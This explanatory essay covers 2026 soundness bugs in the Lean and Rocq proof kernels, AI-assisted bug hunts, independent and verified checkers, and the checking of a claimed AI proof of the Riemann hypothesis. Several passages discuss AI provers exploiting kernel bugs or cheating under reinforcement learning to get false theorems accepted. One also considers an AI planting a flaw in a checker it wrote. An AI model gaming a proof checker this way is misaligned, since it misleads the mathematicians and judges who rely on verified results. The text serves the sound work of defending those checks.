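Even when the challenge file states the right theorem, a judge depends on the kernel to reject invalid proofs. A *soundness bug* is a programming error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People who look for these bugs usually try to prove `False`, because any statement, including the Riemann hypothesis or its negation, then follows in one more line.

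Finding a soundness bug in a kernel doesn't make older theorems false. Proofs written in good faith rarely depend on the faulty code, and people can recheck them once the developers have fixed it. The danger is that an AI prover could find a bug before the people overseeing it do, and use it to get a false theorem accepted.

### The record before 2026

Lean had very few known soundness bugs before 2026. One, in 2022, involved large numbers. Carneiro, who wrote the independent checker lean4lean, says that work on it exposed another.

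Rocq has a longer record, partly because its developers publish a list of critical bugs. The version of the list that came with release 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, covers about twenty years. It has 49 fixed bugs and six that nobody had fixed at the time. People often put the rate at about one critical bug a year, but this list works out at more than two. The fixed bugs fall into these areas:

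| Part of Rocq | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| computing with terms to see whether they are equal | 19 |
| universes | 7 |
| typing rules, mostly for recursion and inductive types | 6 |
| conflicts with axioms, or wrong axioms, in the library | 6 |
| modules, which package definitions for reuse | 5 |
| fast access to the parts of a structure | 3 |
| everything else | 3 |

Some of these bugs lasted for years. One mistake in the treatment of inductive types entered the code in May 2006, and nobody fixed it until January 2014.

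The developers also rate how risky each bug is, and many of the ratings assume an honest user. They describe one bug as unlikely to arise by chance and rate another's risk as "none" because exploiting it takes a specially crafted file. That rating is sensible for a colleague's proof, but a dishonest AI prover could send such a file.

Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, including the circular definitions described earlier. Paulson writes on Machine Logic that it has had few, but more than HOL Light and the related system HOL4, and he recommends either of those to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Their much smaller kernels probably help, but both systems also have fewer users, and most of the AI systems that might come across a bug work in Lean.

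### A search in March

In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for proofs of `False`. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

The bug counts partly reflect how much help the model got, because experts gave it hints and helped it more with some systems than with others. A count of zero can also mean that the model wasn't good enough to find existing bugs. The results therefore don't establish a ranking with Lean's kernel at the top.

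That seems to have happened with Lean. One of the bugs revealed in July was also in lean4lean, because Carneiro had ported that part of his checker from the official kernel. The official kernel had therefore almost certainly contained the bug for some time before the March search.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel ran a check on ordinary definitions and theorems but skipped it for *opaque* definitions, whose contents it never unfolds. A patch came out on 22 July. According to the release notes in Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and comparator wasn't affected.

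The second bug was more serious and got far more attention. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add one when it's odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, and the stunt was part of the launch of a company that uses Candle. He wasn't trying to convince anyone that the conjecture was false. People who read the proof, or asked Claude to read it, could find the trick.

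*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives the chronology. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July, three days after the disproof became public. The Lean developers posted a fix one hour later, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. In some cases the kernel dropped part of a definition without checking its type. Lean's elaborator does check that part, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. The author had to use *metaprogramming*, writing code that constructs a definition and sends it directly to the kernel.

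nanoda did make the check that the official kernel left out. It accepted the proof because of an unrelated mistake in how it checked access to the parts of a structure, and Kumar's proof exploited both mistakes at once. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, but the disproof had been tested against a version from before the fix. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel.

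Two unrelated bugs came to light in the same week, which seems a remarkable coincidence. Kumar believed it was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become good enough to find this sort of bug, so several were found at once. If the model had read the report, publishing a bug before everyone has updated gives dishonest provers a hint, but if Breitner is right, keeping bug reports private wouldn't help much.

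According to Lean's notice, the bug worked even against comparator, the strictest check available at the time. De Moura advised keeping both the kernel and the second checker up to date. The public comparator website began running nanoda by default, with daily updates.

Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could build the bad definition. De Moura called this misguided. The elaborator is outside the trusted base by design, and an attacker who can't get a bad term through it can write the stored proof files directly. He is right, and the kernel itself has to reject the definition. If it relied on the elaborator to filter its input, a judge would have to trust the elaborator too.

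Paulson drew a different lesson, writing that he wasn't aware of "a single instance" in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had let through. Rocq's list contains something close to one, a bug in the module system that a developer named Tassi found by running Rocq's separate checking program on a large mathematical library. However, that program has also shared several of the kernel's bugs.

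### What OpenAI's models found

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI offered to help and used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for bugs. It found six more programming mistakes, and the developers fixed them all. The notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. The three soundness bugs were in the module system, the treatment of universe levels, and the names the kernel uses internally for nested types. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all six mistakes.

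Only the bug in universe levels could get past comparator, and only if the judge hadn't switched on a second checker. All six again required metaprogramming.

OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove `False`, which Selsam also reported. The notes for Lean version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) explain what was wrong in each case.

One bug was in the kernel's cache of past comparisons. The kernel can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, it grouped terms it had found equal, so it would accept that A equals C if it had already confirmed the other two equalities. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on earlier comparisons, and other parts of the kernel weren't written for that. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs compared. An OpenAI agent later built two exploits from this bug, and nanoda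 rejected both.

Another bug was in the kernel's test for whether a term is a proposition. When the kernel couldn't decide, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the term, which disabled a safeguard. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, but the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have this bug.

The last bug was in the *runtime*, the software that manages memory for every Lean program, rather than in the kernel's code. The runtime counts how many places are using each object, and the counter could overflow. Exploiting this took at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which is more than many laptops have, but anyone checking the largest AI proofs needs that much. The bug didn't affect checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

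The table below lists all the soundness bugs that these releases fixed. Each bug is dated by the first release that included its fix, so some of the fixes were ready earlier.

| What failed | Who found it | Which other checks caught it | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| opaque definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator | 22 July |
| nested inductive types | Kumar, with AI assistance | an up-to-date nanoda, but not lean4lean | 28 July |
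| module system, universe levels and internal names (three bugs) | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | nanoda | 10 August |
| stored comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda | 14 September |
| test for propositions | OpenAI's internal models | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda | 14 September |
| memory management | OpenAI's internal models | any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime | 14 September |

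That makes eight bugs in less than two months. Six were in the kernel, or one for every 1,100 to 3,300 lines, depending on the estimate of its size. Researchers had found a similar rate of security bugs in early Java browsers. Lean's developers had kept the kernel fairly small, but it wasn't unusually free of mistakes for its size.

The September release also stopped Lean from building with older versions of GMP, the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions could lead to unsound results.

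The security company Trail of Bits found a related problem while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The fault was in a low-level function for splitting text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company stresses that this wasn't a soundness bug in the kernel, though it would have looked just like one to someone relying on the check marks.

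### Rocq's bugs in August

Two soundness bugs in Rocq appeared in public vulnerability databases in August 2026. VulnCheck describes one in the termination checker for recursive functions, the same component that caused the conflict with propositional extensionality in 2013. The checker missed some cases in which functions call one another. Coq 8.20 introduced the bug, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it.

The other bug concerned the setting that turns universe checking on and off. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* reported that no fix was available. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that the Fedora version of Linux received the bug report on 24 August and closed it on 6 October, after moving to Rocq 9.3.0. Fedora's Rocq users therefore waited six weeks for the repair.

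These bugs are worse than Lean's in one respect. The bug in the termination check needs no plugins or unusual settings, so a proof can exploit it using only ordinary definitions. For both bugs, Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command reports that the false theorem depends on no axioms, so a judge who relied on the axiom audit would have seen nothing wrong.

### Core rules or additions

The bugs in Lean were in the treatment of inductive types and universes, in shortcuts for speed, and in the software underneath. None was in the rule for applying a function or in the basic idea of unfolding definitions. The pattern is the same in Rocq's list, where 19 of the 49 fixed bugs were in the machinery for computing with terms. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", and Breitner says much the same about nested types.

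This supports Paulson's argument for simpler kernels. It is less reassuring for someone who has to judge a Lean proof now, because the kernel needs inductive types to check almost any real mathematics, and a proof of `False` is equally useful to a cheat whichever part of the code accepted it.

Most of these bugs were missing or incomplete checks. When people use Lean honestly, the elaborator sends the kernel well-formed terms, so a kernel that lacks one of these checks still gives the right answer. All of Mathlib could pass through it without exposing the bug. Years of successful use are therefore good evidence that a kernel accepts valid proofs, but much weaker evidence that it rejects invalid ones. Testing whether it does requires deliberately sending it invalid proofs, and until 2026 few people had the time or motive to do so on a large scale.

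### Whether the supply is running out

Fixing a bug leaves one fewer, but a run of discoveries also suggests that there were more bugs than people had thought. It's hard to tell how many remain just from the number found.

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The same method can be applied to bugs. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* bugs, and *m* of these are found by both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. If each search finds ten bugs and nine are found by both, there are probably about 11 altogether, but if only one is found by both, there may be about 100.

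The summer's searches can't supply these numbers. The developers repaired each batch of bugs before the next one arrived, so later searches couldn't find the same bugs again. A proper estimate would need several AI systems to search the same unrepaired version without knowing what the others had found.

The available evidence is mixed on whether these bugs are running out. Selsam's second batch came within weeks of his first and contained entirely different bugs, which suggests that many remained to be found in August. In December, Breitner looked back on "a short spike of bugs" in Lean's kernel, in other checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants, which sounds as though discoveries had slowed. Developers also keep adding bugs. The one in Rocq's termination check was only about two years old, and Lean's developers are now rewriting parts of their kernel to make it simpler, which could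 introduce mistakes before it brings any benefit.

A model's failure to find bugs in a kernel doesn't show that the kernel has none. Claude Opus 4.6 found no bugs in Lean's kernel in March, but stronger models had found several by September. This is a problem for a weak judge, who can have the best available model look for bugs in advance but may face a prover more capable than that model. The judge has the advantage of time, because people can search the kernel for months before a particular proof arrives, and later provers can't exploit a bug fixed in that time.

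De Moura's view changed over these months. In March 2026 he had written confidently about Lean's design, and Paulson cites his essay for the argument that anyone can recheck a proof independently. The summer's findings partly support that argument. The official kernel, which had appeared free of bugs in March, turned out to need independent checking, and nanoda caught most of the bugs. But nanoda also accepted two of the false proofs, one because of its own bug and the other because it shared the official kernel's mistake.

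By October, de Moura was writing that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software", including the kernel. He responded by strengthening the official kernel and shipping the additional kernels that `lake check` can run, and he asked users to report any disagreement between the kernels. This approach is more cautious than trusting one small program, and it fits the evidence better.

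### Whether provers cheat without being asked

In most of these cases, people had asked for the bugs to be found or were at least looking for them. A different worry is that an AI system given a hard theorem to prove might break the kernel without being asked, if that is easier than proving the theorem.

On Xena, Buzzard describes two opposite reactions. Some people think a paper with Lean code must be correct, while others think Lean's soundness bug and AI systems' tendency to exploit flaws in their tests make the Lean code nearly worthless. He considers the truth "more subtle" than either.

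Breitner said he had seen no AI agent try this unless someone asked it to, which is the best evidence against the second view. He spent much of 2026 on kernel bugs, so he was well placed to hear of a case. He had seen "publicity stunts", in which someone made an agent look sneaky, and he called the concern theoretical.

His observation covers what reaches the Lean community. It is weak evidence about training runs inside companies, where outsiders don't see most of a model's attempts. It is debatable whether DeepSeek's invalid proofs count as attempts to cheat, but their effect on a judge would be the same either way.

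In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether anyone would post, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. To count, the proof must pass comparator and get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

The pessimist has a background in cybersecurity and formal methods. He is pessimistic mainly because of commercial pressure. He expects companies to train their models heavily on theorem proving, and says that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were discovered because a model had exploited them during training. According to Lean's release notes, though, the three August bugs were found through adversarial testing.

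The optimist writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. He too thinks that more soundness bugs will appear and that some model will exploit one, but he expects experts to notice quickly. Lean lets them examine a proof in many ways, and an exploit that the kernel accepts is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error if someone writes it as ordinary Lean code and runs it through the elaborator. Experts can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean, where none of the prover's code can run and interfere.

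The optimist's case is strongest for short proofs. He admits he worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large project, now that AI systems can write 100 million lines. Automated searches would help find one, but people would first have to suspect something. Unlike a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a proof of a plausible theorem gives them little reason to.

The result of the bet will be hard to interpret. A proof also counts as flawed if its formal statement is subtly wrong, so the pessimist could win without a kernel bug. And if a false proof fools everyone for the whole year, the optimist will win despite the flaw.

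## Independent and formally verified checkers

After the bugs of summer 2026, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, so that a false proof would have to pass several of them. Breitner also wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

### Rechecking an exported proof

Lean's export program turns a whole project into one text file. Each line describes one item, such as a name, part of an expression or a complete theorem, and refers to earlier items by number. A checker reads the file from top to bottom and tests each definition or theorem in turn. It then accepts or rejects the file, or gives no verdict if the file uses a feature the checker doesn't support.

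Anyone who knows a proof system's rules can write an independent checker for it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that this is "not an afternoon project" but that citizen scientists can manage it. Bailey, who wrote the guide, also wrote nanoda, a Lean checker that shares no code with the official kernel.

Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean, but he derived it directly from the official kernel's C++ code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". It can still catch mistakes that depend on C++, such as some kinds of memory error, but it's a weak test of the kernel's checking logic.

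### Thirty-six checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many checkers on the same tests. In late November 2026 it had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 borderline cases where either answer is acceptable. The valid proofs range from a few lines to the whole of Mathlib. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and it doesn't count declining a test as a mistake.

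In February 2026 the site had five checkers, only three of which Breitner considered serious and complete, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. By December it had 36. People have written checkers in Haskell, Java, Fortran, COBOL, assembly language and TeX, a typesetting language.

Counting the checkers overstates their diversity. Two are builds of the official kernel, and three share the name tenet but use different programming languages. Another began as a copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*.

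Twenty-seven of the 36 checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, accept none of the invalid proofs. The other nine make 29 mistakes between them, often on the same proofs. Fourteen of the invalid proofs are accepted by at least one checker, seven by two or more, and one by six. If the 29 mistakes had been spread across the tests at random, only about three proofs would have been accepted by two or more checkers, and the chance of any being accepted by six would have been well below one in ten thousand.

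Some of this overlap comes from checkers that are versions of each other. But programmers also seem to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Judging by their names, four of the seven proofs that more than one checker wrongly accepts involve nested inductive types, including the one that six checkers accept.

The AI agent Claude Code wrote one of the nine checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes this checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs.

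A perfect score is limited evidence that a checker is sound, because developers can download the invalid proofs and keep fixing a checker until it rejects all of them. A checker that passes is free of the bugs these tests look for, but it may have others.

### The odds of a joint mistake

Suppose that each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is

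1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that also makes the other one fail. The chance that both accept the proof is then about

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Failures with separate causes can still coincide, but this adds less than one in a million to the risk. A judge who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

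Adding a third checker doesn't help much if it has the same weakness. If the checkers failed independently, the chance that all three accept the proof would be one in a billion. If the shared tenth affects all three, the chance stays at about 1 in 10,000. The judge would gain more from a checker that has less in common with the others.

These figures are invented, but a tenth is a plausible guess. Nanoda is known to have shared one of the eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer.

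Checkers can share weaknesses even if nobody copied any code. Two programmers may misunderstand the same sentence in a guide, or use the same library for large numbers. Two checkers written by the same AI model may contain the same mistake. Every Lean checker would also share any contradiction in Lean's logic.

Using more checkers also produces more false alarms. lean4lean wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A judge who requires every checker to agree, as Lean's `--paranoid` option does, will sometimes delay a correct proof until someone finds out which checker is wrong.

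### A prover that searches for the mistake

The calculation above assumes that false proofs arise by accident, unrelated to the checkers' bugs. That is reasonable for an honest mathematician's mistakes, but not for a prover that searches for a false proof both checkers will accept.

Even blind repetition can fool both checkers. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of succeeding, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds. An AI system can easily make that many attempts during training.

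A capable prover could search for bugs deliberately by reading the checkers' public code, looking for missing checks and testing each idea on its own copies before submitting anything. A bug that would affect one honest proof in a billion is as useful to this prover as a common one. The checkers' reliability then depends on whether any false proof exists that they all accept, and whether the prover can find it.

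The checkers don't even need to share a bug, since the Collatz disproof exploited a different one in each of two checkers.

Adding checkers still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to find a bug in each one and exploit them all with a single file. One rejection is enough to alert the judge. An exported proof also doesn't change, so people can recheck it years later with programs that didn't exist when the attacker tested it. Later rechecking protects the mathematical record better than it protects a judge who has to decide today.

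### What con-leche's proof establishes

Breitner supported the growing collection of checkers but thought "the real fix" was a verified checker. His first attempt, begun on 30 July 2026, took a slightly different approach. He asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a small, separate proof system for set theory.

When the checker simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove that the two stand for the same set. When it decided that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e belonged to the set for t. Breitner calls a program like this a *verifying* checker. Such a program produces a separate justification for each theorem it accepts, but doesn't show that the checker is correct in general.

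After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to build all the justifications and make extra checks to get the facts it needed for them. Breitner abandoned it but kept one by-product, a tool that can construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and prove that the result behaves correctly.

His next checker, con-leche, is *verified*. One proof, completed in advance, covers every file anyone might give it. de Moura writes that Claude wrote the program and the proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. Lean's official kernel then checked the proof.

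The theorem is that every environment (the whole list of definitions and theorems) that con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. The model interprets each item as a set, following the translation from Carneiro's thesis.

No file that con-leche accepts can contain a proof of `False`, because the model would then have to contain a member of the empty set. For the same reason, no accepted file can prove 1 = 0 or declare `False` as an axiom.

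Unlike the Arena's tests, the theorem covers all possible input, including files that a prover designed to exploit a bug. If the theorem is correct, a prover can't find a false proof that con-leche's algorithm accepts, no matter how many times it tries.

De Moura describes the result as a proof of consistency, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. A model gives the judge a stronger guarantee. Carneiro's translation maps Lean's natural numbers to the ordinary natural numbers of set theory, so an accepted theorem about Lean's natural numbers also holds for the ordinary ones.

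The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, so even a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. con-leche declines nine of the Arena's tests, six of them valid proofs, but it can check all of Mathlib. In the Arena, this takes 17 minutes of processor time, compared with 34 for the official kernel. Verification doesn't slow con-leche down, because Claude and Breitner completed the proof before anyone ran the program.

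The proof needs maintenance. Färber (2021), in *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, observes that many proof assistants are too complex and change too often for verification to be worthwhile. Lean's kernel is currently being rewritten, and Breitner has to update con-leche and repair its proof with each change. However, AI has made this much less work. Lean included con-leche in October, less than three months after Breitner's first experiment.

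### con-ron and the compiler

The theorem about con-leche concerns its Lean source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it, together with Lean's runtime and a library for large numbers. A bug in the compiler, the runtime or the library could make the running program accept a file that the verified algorithm would reject. The overflowing counter that OpenAI's models found in Lean's runtime was a bug of this kind.

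con-ron is meant to reduce this risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust program *refines* con-leche's checking algorithm. Roughly, this means that con-ron accepts a file only if that algorithm would accept it.

Aeneas makes such a proof possible by translating Rust code into Lean, where people can prove theorems about it. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use Aeneas in a similar way to verify cryptographic code. Aeneas relies on the Rust compiler's guarantees about memory use, so con-ron's proof depends on those guarantees and on the accuracy of the translation.

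Lean and Rust have different compilers and runtimes. If con-leche and con-ron both accept a file, an accidental bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to be the cause, because Rust's compiler would need a matching bug. De Moura recommends running both programs for this reason.

Using both programs gives no protection against a mistake that they share. They use the same algorithm and decline the same nine tests in the Arena. If the formal description of Lean's logic were wrong, or the theorem about con-leche didn't mean what people think, con-ron would have the same problem.

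### lean4lean, MetaRocq and Candle

People had been trying to verify proof checkers for years before con-leche. These projects differ in how much of the program they cover:

| Checker | What the proof establishes | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | every accepted Lean environment has a set-theoretic model | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | the Rust program follows con-leche's algorithm | Aeneas and Rust's compiler |
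| lean4lean | parts of the kernel follow Lean's formal rules; unfinished | the unfinished parts, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| MetaRocq's checker | the program follows Rocq's formal rules | the termination of computation in Rocq, and the tools that make the program run |
| Candle | the machine code produces only valid theorems of higher-order logic | a formal description of the processor |

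lean4lean is the oldest of the three projects for Lean. Carneiro started it after the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 had made the existing outside checkers unusable. He concluded that a fresh start isn't enough to avoid mistakes, and that developers need a process that prevents or corrects them.

The work has been slow. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the description of a January talk, states that nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound. In August, de Moura reported that lean4lean's consistency proof still didn't cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. He expected that anyone trying to complete the proof would have found it. By December, according to Breitner, there were rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

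lean4lean's similarity to the official kernel makes it a poor second opinion, but it makes verifying it especially useful. A proof about lean4lean would show that the official kernel's way of checking proofs is sound, even though it wouldn't rule out mistakes in the C++ code.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a formal description of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used it to write a type checker and prove that it follows the rules of that logic. They had to assume that computations in the logic always end, since proving this inside Rocq would also prove Rocq consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. They describe their approach as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base. The checker also takes the termination test for recursive functions as given, so its proof wouldn't have ruled out the bug that appeared in that test in August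 2026.

Candle, a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, has the most extensive verification of these checkers. It uses CakeML, a compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source code specifies. This let Candle's developers prove a theorem about the machine code itself, and they checked the proof in the related system HOL4. The theorem covers the whole interactive system, including the protection of the theorem type, which other LCF-style systems leave to the programming language.

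Anyone worried about compilers would prefer a checker verified in this way. But Candle checks proofs in higher-order logic, which is weaker than Lean's logic, so somebody would have to translate one of the large Lean proofs before Candle could check it.

### An AI's checker for an AI's proof

People now use con-leche to judge proofs by AI systems, which is uncomfortable because an AI system wrote both the checker and its soundness proof. An older kernel with a recent history of soundness bugs accepted that soundness proof, and the proofs con-leche judges may include some by other copies of the model that wrote it.

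Evidence for con-leche's soundness would be circular if it came from con-leche itself. One of the Arena's tests is a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, which appears to be an export of the checker's own development. The checker accepts this file, but that is very weak evidence of soundness, because an unsound checker might accept a false proof of its own soundness.

The Arena's other verdicts on this file are more informative. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including the official kernel and nanoda, neither of which depends on con-leche. Two reject it, but their rejections are weak evidence against it because they reject 21 and 64 valid-proof tests respectively, counting this one. The remaining seven decline it or run out of time.

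The chain of checkers, each dependent on another, therefore ends with kernels that predate con-leche and that people have studied for other reasons. The AI authorship matters less than it seems to, because a separate program checked the proof of con-leche's soundness theorem. A judge can accept that theorem for the same reason as any other theorem by an AI system.

The chain is useful only if con-leche is more reliable than the official kernel. It can be, because the official kernel has to be right about only one proof, that of con-leche's correctness, and people can spend months examining that proof and rechecking it with other programs. If a judge relied on the official kernel directly, every new proof would give a dishonest prover another chance to exploit a bug.

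Con-leche's algorithm can let a false theorem through only if the algorithm has a flaw, its soundness proof is invalid in a way that hides the flaw, and every program that checked the proof missed the error. An honest mistake by Claude is unlikely to cause all three failures. If the algorithm left out a necessary check, Claude would normally get stuck when trying to prove the algorithm sound.

A more serious possibility is that an AI system deliberately puts a flaw in a checker and uses a kernel bug to get a false soundness proof accepted. After the summer of 2026, nobody can dismiss this as impossible. But the system would have to choose the bug in advance, and anyone could later test the proof with repaired kernels. Developers should recheck con-leche's soundness proof whenever someone finds a soundness bug in a kernel that accepted it.

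People also have to read the soundness theorem, because it depends on formal definitions of Lean's terms, of set theory and of what counts as a model. If someone had defined "model" so loosely that every environment had one, the theorem would be true but worthless, and a kernel would still accept its proof. This is the misformalisation problem again, but here people can review the statement once and then rely on it for every later proof.

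Once the verification of Carneiro's lean4lean is finished, Lean will have soundness proofs from two largely separate efforts. Comparing the two teams' definitions could make mistakes in either set easier to find.

### Trusting the compiler

Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code isn't enough to establish that the program can be trusted. He described an attack on the program that checks passwords at login.

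The attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret password while compiling it. Anyone who reads the login program's source finds nothing wrong, but they might find the change in the compiler's source. The attacker therefore makes the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone compiles a new copy.

The attacker then compiles this version once and deletes the changes from the source. The compiled binary still contains the attack and inserts it into every new version of the compiler it builds, so nobody can find the attack by reading the source of either program.

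The same attack could work against a verified checker. A corrupted Lean compiler could recognise con-leche and make the compiled program accept one chosen false theorem. The proof about con-leche's source would still be correct, and any kernel could confirm it, but the computer would be running a program that didn't match the verified source.

con-ron makes this harder because the attacker would also have to corrupt Rust's compiler. The protection is weaker than for accidental bugs, since someone able to tamper with one compiler might be able to tamper with both. It also does nothing if the attacker controls the judge's computer and can change the answer on the screen.

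Another solution is to prove properties of the machine code, as Candle's developers did. AI systems are making this practical for much larger programs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference library at the machine-code level. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

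If someone did the same for con-ron, judges would have to trust the description of the processor instead of Rust's compiler. They would still have to trust Lean's kernel, the oldest part of the trusted base, because it would have to check the proof. De Moura's current plans are more modest and include verifying parts of Lean's compiler.

### Hardware and set theory

A proof about machine code assumes that the processor follows its specification. Random hardware faults are a minor concern, because a fault is far more likely to crash a checker than to make it accept an invalid proof, and somebody can repeat the check on another machine. A design error could affect every processor of the same model, so it's safer to repeat the check on a different kind of processor.

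More computation cannot remove the assumption about set theory. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes how John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light couldn't prove its own logic consistent, so Harrison proved two slightly different results. He proved the ordinary logic consistent after adding a stronger axiom, and he used the ordinary logic to prove the consistency of a weaker version that lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists.

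con-leche's proof makes a similar compromise by assuming that the set theory behind its model is consistent. If that assumption is false, con-leche could have a flawless proof and flawless hardware and still accept a contradiction.

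## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The note describes the argument only in fragments. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

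The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation for the timing, but the company stood to gain from the proof of a famous theorem. Pollack had imagined a very similar situation in 1997.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They worked through four questions that Buzzard had posted on Xena eight days earlier, as a procedure for judging any Lean code from an AI system:

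1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Mathlib's definition, piece by piece

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. (A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and a is its *real part*.) When the real part of s is greater than 1, zeta is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The places where zeta equals zero determine how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

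Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described in 2025, so Alpöge and Claude didn't need to write one. The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is the whole definition:

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | The Riemann hypothesis is the proposition that |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
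| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if zeta is zero at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1),` | and s isn't 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half. |

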